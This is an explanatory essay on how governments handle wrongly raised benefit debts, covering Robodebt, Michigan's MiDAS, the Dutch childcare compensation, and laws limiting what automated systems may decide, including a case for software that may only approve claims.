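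Australian law requires the government to waive any part of a debt that arose solely from its own error, if the person received the money in good faith. This rule does not cover debts that officials raise within about six weeks. A person who contributed to the error, for example by reporting a shift late, may also lose the protection. Officials can still waive a debt in special circumstances.

| | US Social Security | UK Universal Credit | Australian benefits |
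|---|---|---|---|
| Must Carol repay? | Yes, unless she meets the conditions for waiver | Yes, unless the DWP chooses to waive the debt | Usually not, if she acted in good faith and the agency alone was at fault |
| Time limit | One year to reopen an award for any reason, four for good cause, none for fraud | Six years to sue, but none on deductions from benefit | None since January 2017 |

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended restoring Australia's former six-year limit.

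The argument for repayment is that the money belongs to the public, and someone who gets paid twice in one week can hardly claim to have been misled. But few people could spot a $50 error in a formula they have never seen. A good-faith test separates these two cases better than Britain's rule does, and it gives the agency a reason to check its arithmetic. Hardship also matters under the American test, so Carol might have to document her rent and grocery bills to escape a debt that the clerk created.

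### What a refund leaves out

Suppose the agency wrongly collects $1,400 from Carol and refunds it two years later. Simple interest at 5 percent a year would add $140 for the time she went without the money. Damages could cover further losses, such as $300 in late fees on her rent, or the distress of a false accusation. An apology may matter to her too, but it would not compensate her financially.

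The agency can calculate the refund and interest from its own records, but Carol, an unemployed cook, would have to prove any other losses. If the agency pays only the refund, she has in effect given it an interest-free loan.

### Robodebt's two settlements

By the time the first Robodebt class action settled, the Australian government had promised to refund about A$751 million and had already returned A$707.9 million. The dispute was therefore mostly about interest, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Justice Bernard Murphy approved a payment of A$112 million. After A$8.4 million in legal costs, this left an average of about A$260 for each of roughly 394,000 people.

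Another 254,000 people received no payment, although the settlement ended their right to sue. About 202,000 of them had debts that officials calculated from payslips, bank statements or similar information. Excluding them was reasonable, since those debts were probably real. The other 52,000 or so had debts based on averaged income but had not paid anything. The government cancelled those debts, but they received nothing for the worry or for any money they had borrowed.

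Murphy doubted that the government owed recipients a duty of care, and he saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim of *misfeasance in public office*. Claimants must prove that an official knowingly or recklessly exceeded their powers, knew of the likely harm or was recklessly indifferent to it, and caused a loss.

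In 2024 two recipients, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought to appeal the 2021 settlement. The government agreed in 2025 to pay up to A$548.5 million more, with A$475 million for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia approved the deal in June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The difference between the two settlement sums suggests how much the unseen documents were worth, though the new deal also covers losses that the old one did not.

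| Claimant's situation | Fixed payment | Evidence the claimant must provide |
|---|---|---|
| The government collected more than it has shown the person owed | A$1,750 | None |
| It collected nothing, or no more than a recalculated debt | A$1,000 | Evidence that the averaged debt caused a loss |
| The debt never relied on averaging | None | Not eligible |

People with larger losses can instead ask for an individual assessment, in which the administrator applies the ordinary civil standard of proof. Compensation for a psychiatric illness is capped at A$50,000 and requires medical evidence, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). The settlement also covers some bereaved people who became mentally ill after a death to which a Robodebt had contributed.

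About 125,000 people registered, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*. That is fewer than a third of the 433,000 who had averaged debts. Those who didn't register will get nothing from the new fund, even though the government knows whose money it took. Low registration also allowed larger payments. Paying A$1,750 to all 394,000 people who shared in the 2021 settlement would have cost about A$690 million, much more than the fund.

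Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individual payments for mid-2028, about 13 years after the robodebt pilots began.

SBS puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the two settlements, about A$660 million, and the A$1.76 billion in debts that the government abandoned. If the figure is that sum, most of the "cost" is money the government had no valid claim to. Besides the settlements, the government also had to pay for the refund programme.

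In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Australia's attorney-general, Rowland, called the scheme "illegal and immoral" and blamed the previous government, but the settlement contains no admission of liability.

### Michigan's nine-year case

In December 2014, Michigan's unemployment agency accused Grant Bauserman of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. In September it conceded that he had been eligible and had hidden nothing, and it later returned the money. Bauserman sued that year on behalf of everyone in his position, seeking damages because the state had taken their property without a fair hearing.

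According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), an appeal court dismissed the case in 2017 because it had been filed too late. Two years later the Supreme Court revived it, ruling that the six-month deadline ran from the day the agency first took someone's money. This allowed Bauserman's claim to proceed but excluded anyone who had first lost money before 9 March 2015, even though MiDAS had been running since 2013.

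The agency also argued that people could already use the benefit appeals system. In July 2022 the court rejected this argument, four to three. It held that people can claim damages for a breach of the state constitution unless the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right, or another branch has provided an adequate remedy, meaning one that protects the right at least as well as a lawsuit would. Appealing a benefit decision did not meet that test because it could not make up for a seizure without proper notice or a hearing.

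Justice David Viviano dissented, arguing that only the legislature may create a right to damages and that the majority's test gave legislators little guidance on what would count as an adequate remedy. The ruling does make the state's liability harder to predict. But legislators can limit that liability by creating a good remedy of their own, which would probably reach people sooner than nine years of litigation.

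The state agreed to pay $20 million in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan reported about 3,200 people would share the money, an average of $6,250 before legal fees. Their lawyer said all would recover "more than 100 percent of their losses".

Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) put the number of affected workers at about 40,000, so only about 8 percent received a share of the settlement. The deadline explains part of the gap. The class definition in the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023) also required that the agency had collected money and that the automated process had made the fraud finding. People wrongly accused by an investigator did not qualify, although the state had reversed nearly 10,000 findings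 in cases involving investigators. Some of those left out had already received refunds, but the settlement gave them nothing for other losses.

### Suing the officials and the software companies

Patti Jo Cahoo and others instead sued three contractors and nineteen agency employees in federal court in 2017. MiDAS had charged Cahoo $34,475, of which $28,380 was a penalty. The case is known as *Cahoo v. SAS*, but by late 2020 the software company SAS was no longer a defendant. The remaining companies were FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS, and CSG Government Solutions, which advised the agency and managed the project.

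Dividing the blame was difficult. FAST wrote the code using rules the agency supplied. CSG had recommended spreading earnings evenly when better information was missing, and had urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud. But it had also proposed that an examiner review each decision and that the questionnaire make the accusation clear. The agency did neither, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG Government*.

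The companies argued that the agency had made the decisions. In the *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, Judge David Lawson held that a jury could still find that both companies had caused the harm, because wrongful findings were a foreseeable result of their work. He also rejected FAST's defence that it had followed instructions in good faith. State law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims, and a program did not qualify as one.

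*Qualified immunity* protects American officials from damages unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established. In June 2023 a federal appeal court granted it to the last two supervisors in the case. Lawson had already refused to let the case proceed as a class action, which left four claimants. None of them had lost ongoing benefits, and the agency had issued notices months or years before it took their money. The majority called MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy" but found no precedent that would have warned the supervisors about these particular forms, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. A dissenting judge would have let a jury decide.

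The four claimants dropped their case against the contractors in January 2024 after a settlement, as Muyskens (2024) reported in *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*. They received $180,000 in total, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. That is about a third of 1 percent of the $52 million price of MiDAS. Both companies said they would have won at trial, but no jury decided whether a vendor must pay for building such a system.

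### What a contract can shift

Government software contracts commonly require the vendor to fix defects and to cover certain claims against the agency, such as those over copyright or leaked data. They also commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at an amount based on its fees. If the cap is $10 million and a coding error costs the agency $30 million, the agency pays the other $20 million. If the agency ordered software that applies an unlawful rule, a vendor that coded the rule accurately may have fulfilled its contract.

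An agency can't use a vendor contract to transfer its duty to pay people what the law gives them. Claimants usually can't sue the vendor for breaking the contract, because they aren't parties to it, but the contract can still help them as evidence. FAST had promised that its templates would comply with federal and state law on delivering notices, and Lawson cited that promise as a sign that FAST shared responsibility for the system's legality.

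### Believing the parents

The Dutch government took almost the opposite approach to proof. In 2020 it decided to pay victims of the childcare benefits scandal at least €30,000 each in compensation. It expected several thousand victims, but 44,000 people eventually received the money.

Parents could qualify for compensation if they had lost the allowance without receiving a "stop letter", which would have given them a chance to respond. Officials assumed that the tax authority's record of these letters was incomplete, so they believed parents who said they had received none. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven insiders and internal documents, reported that at least 20,000 of those compensated were not really victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). According to these sources, officials warned from the start that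 many of these parents had received letters, but politicians blocked the use of the records. Earlier in 2026, government auditors had found no reason to doubt the records' accuracy.

The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the report. It replied that nobody could say how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file, and that it had chosen to prioritize the parents' accounts. Its point about the number is fair, since a letter on file doesn't prove that it arrived or that officials treated the family properly.

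Twenty thousand wrong payments of €30,000 each would come to at least €600 million. The government's estimates for the whole operation, which also includes debt relief and help for children, had passed €5 billion by 2023. The basic payment was granted leniently, but parents who had lost more than €30,000 needed an individual assessment, and many waited years for one. Some went to court just to get a decision.

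Even if NRC's figure is right, it doesn't show that the government should have refused everyone who lacked proof. With 20,000 wrong payments and 24,000 right ones, refusing all 44,000 would have been better only if turning away a real victim did less than about 83 percent as much harm as paying someone who wasn't one. Few people would accept that it did, after what the tax authority had done to these families. The case for paying is weaker for the parents who qualified because of a missing letter, since all the disputed payments fall in that group.

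The Dutch government could have checked its own records. It was reasonable to start by believing parents, because the tax authority had a duty to keep proof of its letters and should bear the loss if that proof was missing. Australia's wage law works similarly, but it lets an employer disprove a worker's claim with other evidence. The Dutch government refused to look at evidence that might have disproved a parent's claim. Some wrong payments were acceptable in order to pay victims quickly, but the payments made after officials had warned that usable records existed are much harder to defend.

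Reclaiming the money now would again raise the question of good faith. A parent who forgot a letter from ten years ago is in much the same position as Carol with her extra $50 a week, and the state had the means to check. A parent who lied about the letter does not have that excuse.

### Has liability changed how agencies behave?

Michigan switched off automated fraud findings in August 2015, before any court had ruled against it. The director of the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency made the change because staff had warned that the system was finding fraud too often, although she kept defending its legality to the federal government. A 2017 settlement in another case, *Zynda*, then made the changes binding, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings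 based solely on discrepancies that a computer had identified. The lawsuits probably made the practice harder to resume, but they don't seem to have been the main reason it stopped.

They didn't stop the agency from collecting too early, either. It had taken Bauserman's tax refund while his protest was pending. During the pandemic, workers repaid benefits before the agency resolved their protests and appeals, and it later settled a class action over this, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024). The 2022 ruling on damages came too late to deter much of that conduct. The agency has since added six advocates to help people with appeals, according to its *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic era lawsuit* (2025). The Michigan Attorney General's 2022 announcement of the Bauserman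 settlement, *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False*, also credited the agency with more than 62,000 overpayment waivers.

Australia's record is less encouraging. Less than a year after Murphy approved the A$112 million settlement, another automated process began unlawfully cancelling job seekers' benefits and continued for more than two years. This may be partly because the people who design these systems rarely pay for the errors; taxpayers funded both Robodebt settlements. The Mansfield Courier reported in 2025 that the National Anti-Corruption Commission was investigating six people over the scheme. An investigation could matter more to an individual official than a payment from the treasury.

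The amounts were also small compared with the expected gains. The government had hoped to save A$1.7 billion, and the 2021 settlement cost less than 7 percent of that. Cancelling the debts and refunding the money removed far more of the financial benefit. Automatic interest on every reversed debt, charged to the department's own budget, would be a smaller penalty than the 2026 settlement, but managers would have to pay it while they were still running the scheme.

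## What automated systems may be allowed to decide

Refunds and damages reach people only after a system has harmed them, but legislators can also limit in advance what software may do without a person involved. If wrongly stopping a payment does more harm than wrongly making one, an agency needs stronger evidence to stop a payment than to make one. In that case, it makes sense to give software more freedom to grant claims than to refuse them.

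### Nine actions, from a grant to a seizure

The table lists nine actions an agency can take, ordered roughly from least to most harmful if the agency is wrong. Each row gives one existing legal rule.

| Action and source of the rule | Evidence | Human role | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant (German benefits law) | The claim meets the legal conditions | None, unless something about the case calls for an official | The decision |
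| Flag (EU data law) | No set level | None, but a score that others rely on heavily counts as a decision | Information about the logic used, if it counts as a decision |
| Ask for evidence (US unemployment benefit) | A data match | Staff verify the match | What the match shows, with time to respond |
| Hold (US unemployment benefit) | More than an unresolved doubt, if the person is already on benefit | Staff settle the doubt | A chance to respond first |
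| Reduce (German benefits law) | The facts that matter to the decision | None, unless something about the case calls for an official | Usually a chance to comment first, though not for routine income adjustments |
| Cancel (*Goldberg v. Kelly*, on US welfare) | Evidence from a hearing | An impartial official decides | Reasons, before payment stops |
| Raise a debt (US unemployment benefit) | An independently verified match | Staff must take part | A chance to respond first |
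| Penalise (US unemployment benefit) | Evidence of intent | Only staff may find fraud | A chance to respond first |
| Seize (Michigan's constitution) | A debt established by a fair procedure | Somebody hears the person's case | Notice and a hearing before the state takes money |

The order is only approximate. A cut of $10 a week that nobody notices for ten years costs someone $5,200, which is more than most people would lose in a short hold. Still, the actions near the bottom are usually harder to undo. An agency can delete a flag before it affects anyone, but if someone's car is repossessed because the agency seized their tax refund, returning the refund won't bring back the car.

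Agencies can also make a harmful action look milder than it is. A request for a payslip amounts to a cancellation if the program stops the benefit whenever nobody replies. Legislators should therefore rank an action by what happens if nobody intervenes. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support, is more careful when people don't reply. *Securing the NDIS for future generations* (2026), a page from the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), which runs the scheme, commits the agency to at least five attempts at contact over three to four months before it suspends the plan of someone who hasn't supplied information.

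Some critics would require a person to be involved in more of these actions. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, want human oversight of any decision that could harm someone, involves discretion, or could be made less prone to error by a person. The last condition could cover nearly every grant too. They also want anyone whose legal rights a decision affects to be told its legal and factual basis and how to challenge it, which is easier to apply.

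### How approve-only automation works

Under approve-only automation, a claim goes through these steps:

1. Software checks whether reliable records prove every legal condition.
2. If they do, it grants the claim at once.
3. If they don't, it asks for the missing fact or passes the claim to a member of staff. It can't refuse.
4. The member of staff grants the claim or refuses it, and gives reasons for a refusal.
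5. Auditors recheck a random sample of both grants and refusals.

When the records support only part of a claim, the software should pay that part and send the rest to staff. If someone claims $500 and the records support only $300, it pays $300 and refers the other $200. Otherwise an agency could label almost any refusal an approval by paying a small part of the claim.

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 8,000 are entitled. Staff would wrongly refuse 10 percent of the entitled applicants and wrongly pay 5 percent of the rest. A cautious program can confirm 60 percent of the entitled applicants from records, and it wrongly approves 1 percent of those who aren't entitled.

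| | Entitled people refused | Others paid | Claims for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide every claim | 800 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Software may only approve | 320 | 119 | 5,180 |
| Software also refuses whatever it can't confirm | 3,200 | 20 | 0 |

The 320 figure is probably too low, because the claims left for staff would be the harder ones. If staff never made mistakes on the easy claims, they would still wrongly refuse 800 people, and the only gain would be faster payment. But the last row shows why a program that is good at approving claims may be very bad at refusing them. When it can't confirm a claim, often the only reason is that the records are incomplete.

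### Existing rules that come close

The US Social Security Administration has a fast track for disability claims called Quick Disability Determination. A statistical model picks out applications that are very likely to succeed and easy to verify, and a state examiner then decides them. If the examiner can't make a fully favourable decision, federal regulations require the claim to return to the ordinary procedure, so no claim can be denied on the fast track. This is more cautious than approve-only automation because a person also makes the approvals. It probably also favours applicants whose doctors keep good electronic records over those with the same illness and paper files, who have to wait longer.

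German benefits law, often cited as a model, allows automated refusals as well as approvals. Since 2017, the tenth book of the Social Code has let agencies issue fully automated decisions if nothing about the case calls for an official. The agency must consider relevant facts that a person supplies, even if the automated process would not have looked for them. The federal data protection act comes closer to an approve-only rule for insurers, letting them decide a claim entirely by software if the customer gets what they asked for.

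Health insurance laws in several US states also treat automated denials more strictly than approvals. In California, software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Texas bars automated systems from making such denials even in part, and since July 2026 Arizona has required a medical director to review each one individually. These laws mainly govern private insurers. A law that reserves refusals for people also has to make sure they have time to read the file, because a clinician's signature may otherwise mean little. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

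### Slow queues, fraud and limited budgets

If software grants the easy claims, people with harder claims still wait for staff to decide them. Whether they wait longer than before depends on what the agency does with the time it saves. Suppose 6,000 easy claims take staff half an hour each and 4,000 hard ones take two hours each, or 11,000 hours in all. Staff who together work 1,100 hours a week would need ten weeks. With the easy claims automated, they could finish the hard ones in just over seven. But if managers cut 60 percent of the staff because software now handles 60 percent of claims, the hard claims would take about 18 weeks.

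If an automated system can only approve claims, the claims it doesn't approve need a deadline, because a claim left undecided is in effect refused. Australia's new disability law gives the agency 90 days to decide whether to reassess someone's plan and treats the request as refused if it hasn't decided by then, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment* (2026). This lets the person seek a review, but it also produces a refusal that no official has made. For people with little money, a provisional payment after the deadline would be safer.

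Fraudsters may learn what the software approves. If it pays any claim under $500 for a listed item, they will claim $499. Random checks help because nobody can learn to avoid them. If staff check 5 percent of automatic approvals, someone who files 20 false claims has a 64 percent chance of facing at least one check. Someone who files only one will usually get away with it, so the software should also rely on records that claimants can't alter, such as payroll tax data, and pay only up to a modest limit.

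Objections about budgets are harder to answer. Paying entitled people faster adds nothing to what the state already owes them, but wrong approvals and the staff who handle refusals both cost money. Approve-only automation is best suited to entitlements where one person's award doesn't reduce another's. With a fixed hardship fund, a person may need to compare applicants before anyone is paid.

### Why recovery must be limited too

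If an agency approves claims instantly but reclaims the money years later, it has only delayed the refusal. The Dutch childcare allowance worked much like this.

Suppose software approves 10,000 claims for $3,000 each and 2 percent of the approvals are wrong. If the agency can reclaim everything, 200 people who have probably spent the money will each owe $3,000. Many would have been better off if they had been refused at once, because they could have looked for other help. Requiring an official to approve each repayment demand wouldn't protect them, since they were in fact overpaid.

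The agency could still recover money from anyone who lied or hid something it had asked about. But if the mistake was visible in records the agency held when it approved the claim, the agency should bear the loss and correct only future payments. German benefits law generally works this way. Officials usually can't reclaim past payments from someone who relied on a decision in good faith, unless that person was deceitful or grossly negligent. In the example, the mistakes would cost the agency at most $600,000, or 2 percent of the money paid out. Bearing this cost gives managers a reason to improve the software, but it may also lead them to set it so cautiously that it approves hardly anyone.

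Australia's disability law takes a riskier approach. Participants must keep records of the support they pay for, typically for three years, and may have to repay the money if they can't produce one. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called this potentially "a very blunt instrument", according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). A man who paid a carer $300 a week and lost ten weekly invoices could have to repay $3,000, even though he received the care.

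Late amendments reduced that danger. The agency must now explain a debt, give the participant 28 days to respond, and accept other evidence of the service if the required record is missing. The man could send bank statements and a letter from the carer. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing also reports that the threshold for waiving small debts rose from $200 to $500, but the agency may still choose to collect them.

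### Four other approaches

When software can grant a claim at once, most claimants would surely rather have the money today than wait for a human decision. An agency with a fixed number of staff can also spend more time on disputed cases if it doesn't have to sign every easy grant. A general right to a human decision would give everyone a person to talk to, and some claimants want to explain themselves even when they expect to win. A right to ask for a person after an automatic grant, for instance to dispute the amount, keeps most of that advantage.

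Letting a program approve claims but not refuse them can't lead to more wrongful refusals than letting the same program do both, even if it is more accurate than staff. Others would let software make both decisions once it passes strict accuracy tests, because staff make mistakes too and may wrongly refuse more people. But if a program would wrongly refuse 2 percent of entitled people and staff would wrongly refuse 6 percent, an approve-only program would still approve 980 of every 1,000 entitled people and pass the other 20 to staff, who would grant some of those claims. The program's accuracy is a good reason to automate more approvals, but the case for letting it refuse claims has to rest on lower costs, quicker answers or fewer wrong payments.

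Germany's general law on administrative procedure bans the automation of discretionary decisions. Such a ban would stop a program from deciding whether cancelling a benefit is too harsh, but it would not have stopped HMRC from suspending Child Benefit over missing return flights, because whether a family came home is a question of fact. A strict ban would also stop a program from using discretion in a claimant's favour. A ban on automating discretion works best alongside a rule that programs may only approve claims, which prevents automated refusals based on facts.

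In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that government should use AI much more widely, with stronger review. Agencies would document each system's purpose, tests and versions, and a major change to a model could require the same public process as a change to a rule. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. One audit can cover many decisions, so the amount of checking need not grow as fast as the caseload.

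This would have exposed Robodebt's averaging rule early, provided that outsiders could read the file. But a review triggered by software changes would not have caught the unlawful cancellations of Australian unemployment benefit, because the law changed and the software didn't. Caputo is also writing about government as a whole, including pollution standards, where a mistake rarely leaves a household without rent next week. An audit may show that a system is right 98 percent of the time and still not help a claimant in the other 2 percent. Strong review is worth having, but people would need to keep their payments during it.

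### European Union law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right has wide exceptions. A national law can authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, and Germany's benefits law does this.

An agency might also try to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice restricted this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have been responsible for the decision.

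The same reasoning could apply to a benefits agency whose staff almost always follow a risk score. It applies less clearly to a score that only selects files for checking, because a check may affect someone less seriously than losing a loan.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The category covers AI used to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" those benefits, so the same rules apply to a system that only approves claims and one used to recover money. The Act does not ban automated refusals, but it requires risk management, good data and human oversight, and public authorities must also assess the effects on people's rights.

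These duties don't apply yet. Legislators agreed in June 2026 to amend the Act, and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the deadline for this group of systems moved back 16 months to 2 December 2027. The duties did not change. A separate rule, in effect since 2 August 2026, requires disclosure when people are dealing with AI and may already cover a benefits chatbot. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the high-risk rules demand too much and that the amendments mostly bought time. Claimants complain instead that they must wait longer for the protection.

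The AI Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a system like Robodebt or MiDAS would probably fall outside the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exclusion and could still apply.

### British and American rules

Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions by software alone. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and get a person to intervene. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain more restricted. Disability benefit decisions depend on health records, but the Social Security Act 1998 already lets a computer make benefit decisions, which may give the government the legal authority it needs to automate them.

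These safeguards apply only when no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Ministers can define by regulation what counts as meaningful. They could strengthen the law by requiring staff to have enough time and the power to disagree, or weaken it by accepting a quick signature.

In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office set rules for "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used as a principal basis for decisions about government benefits. Federal agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them and maintain human oversight. People harmed by a decision should be able to get a timely human review and appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply, although their officials can grant waivers. According to figures cited by Caputo, federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, of which 445 were high-impact.

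The memorandum covers only federal agencies. States run unemployment insurance and SNAP, so a claimant like Carol depends mainly on state law, the Constitution and the older federal guidance for those programmes. Like the AI Act, the memorandum applies the same general duties to systems that approve claims as to those that refuse them.

### Australia lets computers exercise discretion

Australia went further in August 2026 with a disability law that lets a computer program exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgement or form a "state of mind", such as being satisfied that a claim is valid. By 2024, Australian statutes contained 46 provisions letting computers make decisions, but Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier provision that explicitly covered discretion.

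According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the agency's chief executive must publish an instrument listing circumstances that a program can check objectively and whether each one always leads to a yes or a no. For example, a program could approve a cheap piece of equipment that is on an approved list and fits the participant's plan. Any case the instrument doesn't cover goes to a person.

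The chief executive has in effect exercised the discretion once, in advance, for everyone in the same circumstances. This makes results consistent, and anyone can read the rule before it applies, which was not true of Robodebt. But discretion exists partly to deal with cases nobody foresaw. From December 2026, people must submit claims within 90 days unless there are exceptional circumstances. A program can check whether a claim met that deadline, but it can't take into account that the claimant spent those months in intensive care unless somebody has entered that information.

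The government's main practical argument is volume. The agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing considers it impossible to do this by hand. This is a very good argument for automatic approval but a weaker one for automatic rejection. If 2 percent of claims failed a check and each took a person five minutes to review, the work would take 1,100 hours a day, or about 150 full-time staff. The agency could reduce this workload by returning incomplete forms for correction instead of rejecting them.

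Brennan and colleagues proposed that programs should generally not exercise discretion, except "for the clear and unambiguous benefit of the affected person". They noted that every example in the government's original memorandum was a rejection. The revised memorandum added the equipment example, but the government did not adopt the exception. It could have adopted it without redesigning the system, by keeping the circumstances that always lead to approval and sending all other cases to staff.

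The exception needs a careful definition of benefit. NDIS providers can claim payment from a participant's limited budget. If a provider bills for a visit that never happened, approving the claim takes money from the disabled person. Before approving a claim, a program that pays providers therefore needs evidence that the service took place.

### Checks on the Australian programs

Under the new power, only the chief executive may replace a program's result, and the chief executive can't delegate the task. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing presents this restriction as accountability at the highest level. Brennan and colleagues object that it creates a bottleneck and that nothing obliges the chief executive to consider a request. They are right about the bottleneck, because even if only one claim in 10,000 went wrong, the chief executive would have 66 to correct every day. Existing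 rights to a review continue, but the law doesn't create new ones for automated actions that lack them.

The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that programs act lawfully, and notices must disclose that a computer took the action. Failing to do either does not by itself make the action invalid, because the government didn't want an administrative error to call the validity of thousands of payments into question. That is sensible for approvals, which nobody would want to undo for lack of a notice. For refusals, France has the opposite rule, and a fully automated administrative decision is void if it doesn't disclose the use of an algorithm. Australia could have combined the two rules by protecting only favourable decisions from invalidity.

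The agency's annual report must describe the kinds of automated action that turned out to be wrong, but it doesn't have to give error rates. One July amendment requires the chief executive to publish an instrument seven days before making it. That gives a disability organisation very little time to find a lawyer and test the rule against real cases.

The committee examining the bill received over 4,000 submissions, and the majority's only recommendation was to pass it, according to APS's *NDIS Bill passing the Senate*. SBS's *Controversial NDIS changes get last-minute green light* reports that the Senate approved it by 28 votes to 12 after the government made a deal with the Coalition and announced 63 late changes. The department's summary of the August amendments lists none on automation, and Senator David Pocock still considered the automation provisions unacceptable, according to Ability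 News' *The end of the NDIS*. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August, and it became law the next day.

The NDIA now uses the power to process claims and payments. It promises that people will continue to make complex or discretionary decisions, including those on plans. But the law lets the minister add other decisions to the list by legislative instrument, which Parliament can reject. The government is already considering automated checks of applicants' age and residency.

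Human approval of plans may also be a weaker safeguard than it seems. The NDIA promised in *a new way of planning* (2025) that trained staff would always approve plans. But Brennan and colleagues report that, under the planned system, staff could not change the budget the assessment tool produces and could only ask for a new assessment. That would repeat the problem with Australia's aged-care tool, whose results assessors can't override.

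From February 2027, plans that expire will renew automatically, with any cuts to support budgets that the minister has ordered. The government regards renewal as an effect of the law itself that requires no decision by a person or program, so the new safeguards for automated decisions don't apply. Participants can ask for a change if their circumstances have changed significantly, and those who need 24-hour care can seek a variation within 90 days. Someone who doesn't ask could lose part of their support without any official reviewing their case.
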